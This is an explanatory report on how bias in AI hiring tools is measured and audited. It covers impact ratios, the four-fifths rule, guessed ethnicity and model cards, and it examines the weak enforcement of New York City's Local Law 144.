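Ignoring combinations of traits is also risky. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, and a model selects 70 white women, 70 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for each sex and for each race, so checking sex and race separately would miss the gaps between the four groups. Grazioso and colleagues describe checking many subgroups but weighting each gap by the subgroup's size. This avoids overreacting to a gap in a group of eight people, but it also means that serious harm to a small group may count for little.

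A developer can get around small samples by submitting pairs of applications that differ in a single detail, such as the name. Each pair provides its own comparison, and the developer can create as many pairs as it needs. But the test finds only bias that this detail triggers, so changing names won't reveal a penalty for career breaks.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines sets a threshold of 0.8 for a figure called the impact ratio:

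impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate

In the example of the disabled applicants, 40% divided by 50% is exactly 0.8, so the model passes. If it had selected 19 of the 50 disabled applicants instead of 20, the ratio would be 0.76 and the model would fail.

A model can also pass the rule despite a large difference between groups, or fail it because of a tiny one. A model that selects 98% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, although it rejects women ten times as often as men. A model that selects 2% of men and 1.5% of women has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, although the difference is only one applicant in 200.

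With many applicants, a company can pass the four-fifths rule despite a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A company that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women would pass, because 41% is more than four-fifths of 50%. The federal guidelines allow agencies to consider statistical significance in such cases, but a developer who calculates only the ratio won't notice the problem. Publishing the number of people in each group and the margin of error would let readers judge whether chance could explain the gap.

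### When nobody recorded the group

Many employers don't know their applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law can restrict guesses about it as well as recorded data. Where guessing is lawful, wrong guesses can hide a gap between ethnic groups.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority. The employer hires 30 of them and 360 of the other 900, so the hiring rates are 30% and 40% and the impact ratio is 0.75. An auditor who has no record of ethnicity guesses it from surnames and home areas, and is right for 80% of minority applicants and 95% of everyone else.

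The auditor's "minority" group then contains 80 minority applicants and 45 others. If the mistakes are unrelated to hiring, the employer hired 42 of these 125 people, or 34%. The rate for everyone else is still about 40%, so the ratio rises to 0.84 and the employer passes.

Mistakes in guessing people's ethnicity can also exaggerate a gap. If the employer was prejudiced against particular surnames, guesses based on surnames will pick out the people the employer treated worst and miss minority applicants it treated better. An auditor can check the guesses against a smaller sample of people who have stated their ethnicity, although those who answer may differ from those who don't.

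### What documents can prove

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for data sets in 2018. A datasheet records the data's purpose, contents and suitable uses, and how its creators collected and labelled it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and give test results for different groups. ISO/IEC ask for similar facts about data, including who funded it and how many errors it contains for each group.

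These documents help buyers spot unsuitable uses, such as applying one branch's hiring records to applicants elsewhere. A dated record can also show that the employer chose its threshold before seeing the results.

However, outsiders can't verify a document's accuracy from the document alone. A model card might report a gap of five points between groups because the developer tested only graduates. Outsiders need the test data or access to the model to find that out.

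Companies' public reports under the G7's Hiroshima code give weaker evidence about any particular model. A reader can use them to compare a company's promises with its later conduct, but not to measure how a hiring model treats women.

A common test method would make results easier to compare. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) cites a 2023 Indian telecommunications standard that sets out a procedure for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, including certification.

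### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it independently audited within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations of the two.

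The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the hiring example could publish a ratio of 0.5 for women and keep using its model, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination case. The city's rules also let auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense, since 2% of 1,000 applicants is only 20 people, but a small minority might never appear in the ratios.

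For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias at the top of the ranking, where employers choose whom to interview. Suppose 300 of 600 men and 200 of 400 women score above the median, but the top 100 applicants are 80 men and 20 women. Both groups' rates are 50%, so the audit's ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100, it interviews 5% of the women and 13.3% of the men, a ratio of 0.375.

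Auditors also have considerable freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave them to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for an auditing firm and built software for these audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), reports problems with the law's data requirements, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data.

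### Who decides whether the law applies

The law's biggest weakness is its scope. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, but the final version covers only those that substantially assist or replace human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the law doesn't apply to employers if human managers play the predominant role. Employers decide for themselves whether their managers do.

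*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits, so fewer than 5% had posted one. It also found 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count of 19 audits in the law's first six months.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their managers had the final say. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers avoided the tools because of the law, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. Audits were also hard to find on company websites. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

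This gives employers a reason not to publish their audits. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 risks a lawsuit, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the rule or is exempt from it.

### The state's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one.

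The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints don't solve this well, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations. The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. More inspectors should find more missing audits, but they will still have to establish whether each employer's tool is covered by the law.

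### Self-reporting elsewhere

Evidence from 2026 on other rules is thinner. In August, City & State (2026) reported on a state comptroller's review, which noted that New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The record could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI, and the total doesn't show how many tools are missing from the report.

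PYMNTS reported in 2026 that California regulators had increased their scrutiny of AI hiring tools amid reports of racial bias (*California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*).

New York's experience suggests that letting a firm decide whether a rule applies does more damage than letting it choose a threshold. Applicants and regulators can object to a lenient threshold if the employer publishes it along with its results, but they have nothing to examine if the employer privately decides that it is exempt.

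A better rule would require every employer that uses software to rank or screen applicants to declare it, including those that claim an exemption. Employers claiming that managers make the real decisions could also report how often those managers follow the software's recommendations. If managers follow them in 98% of cases, a regulator would have good reason to doubt the claim.
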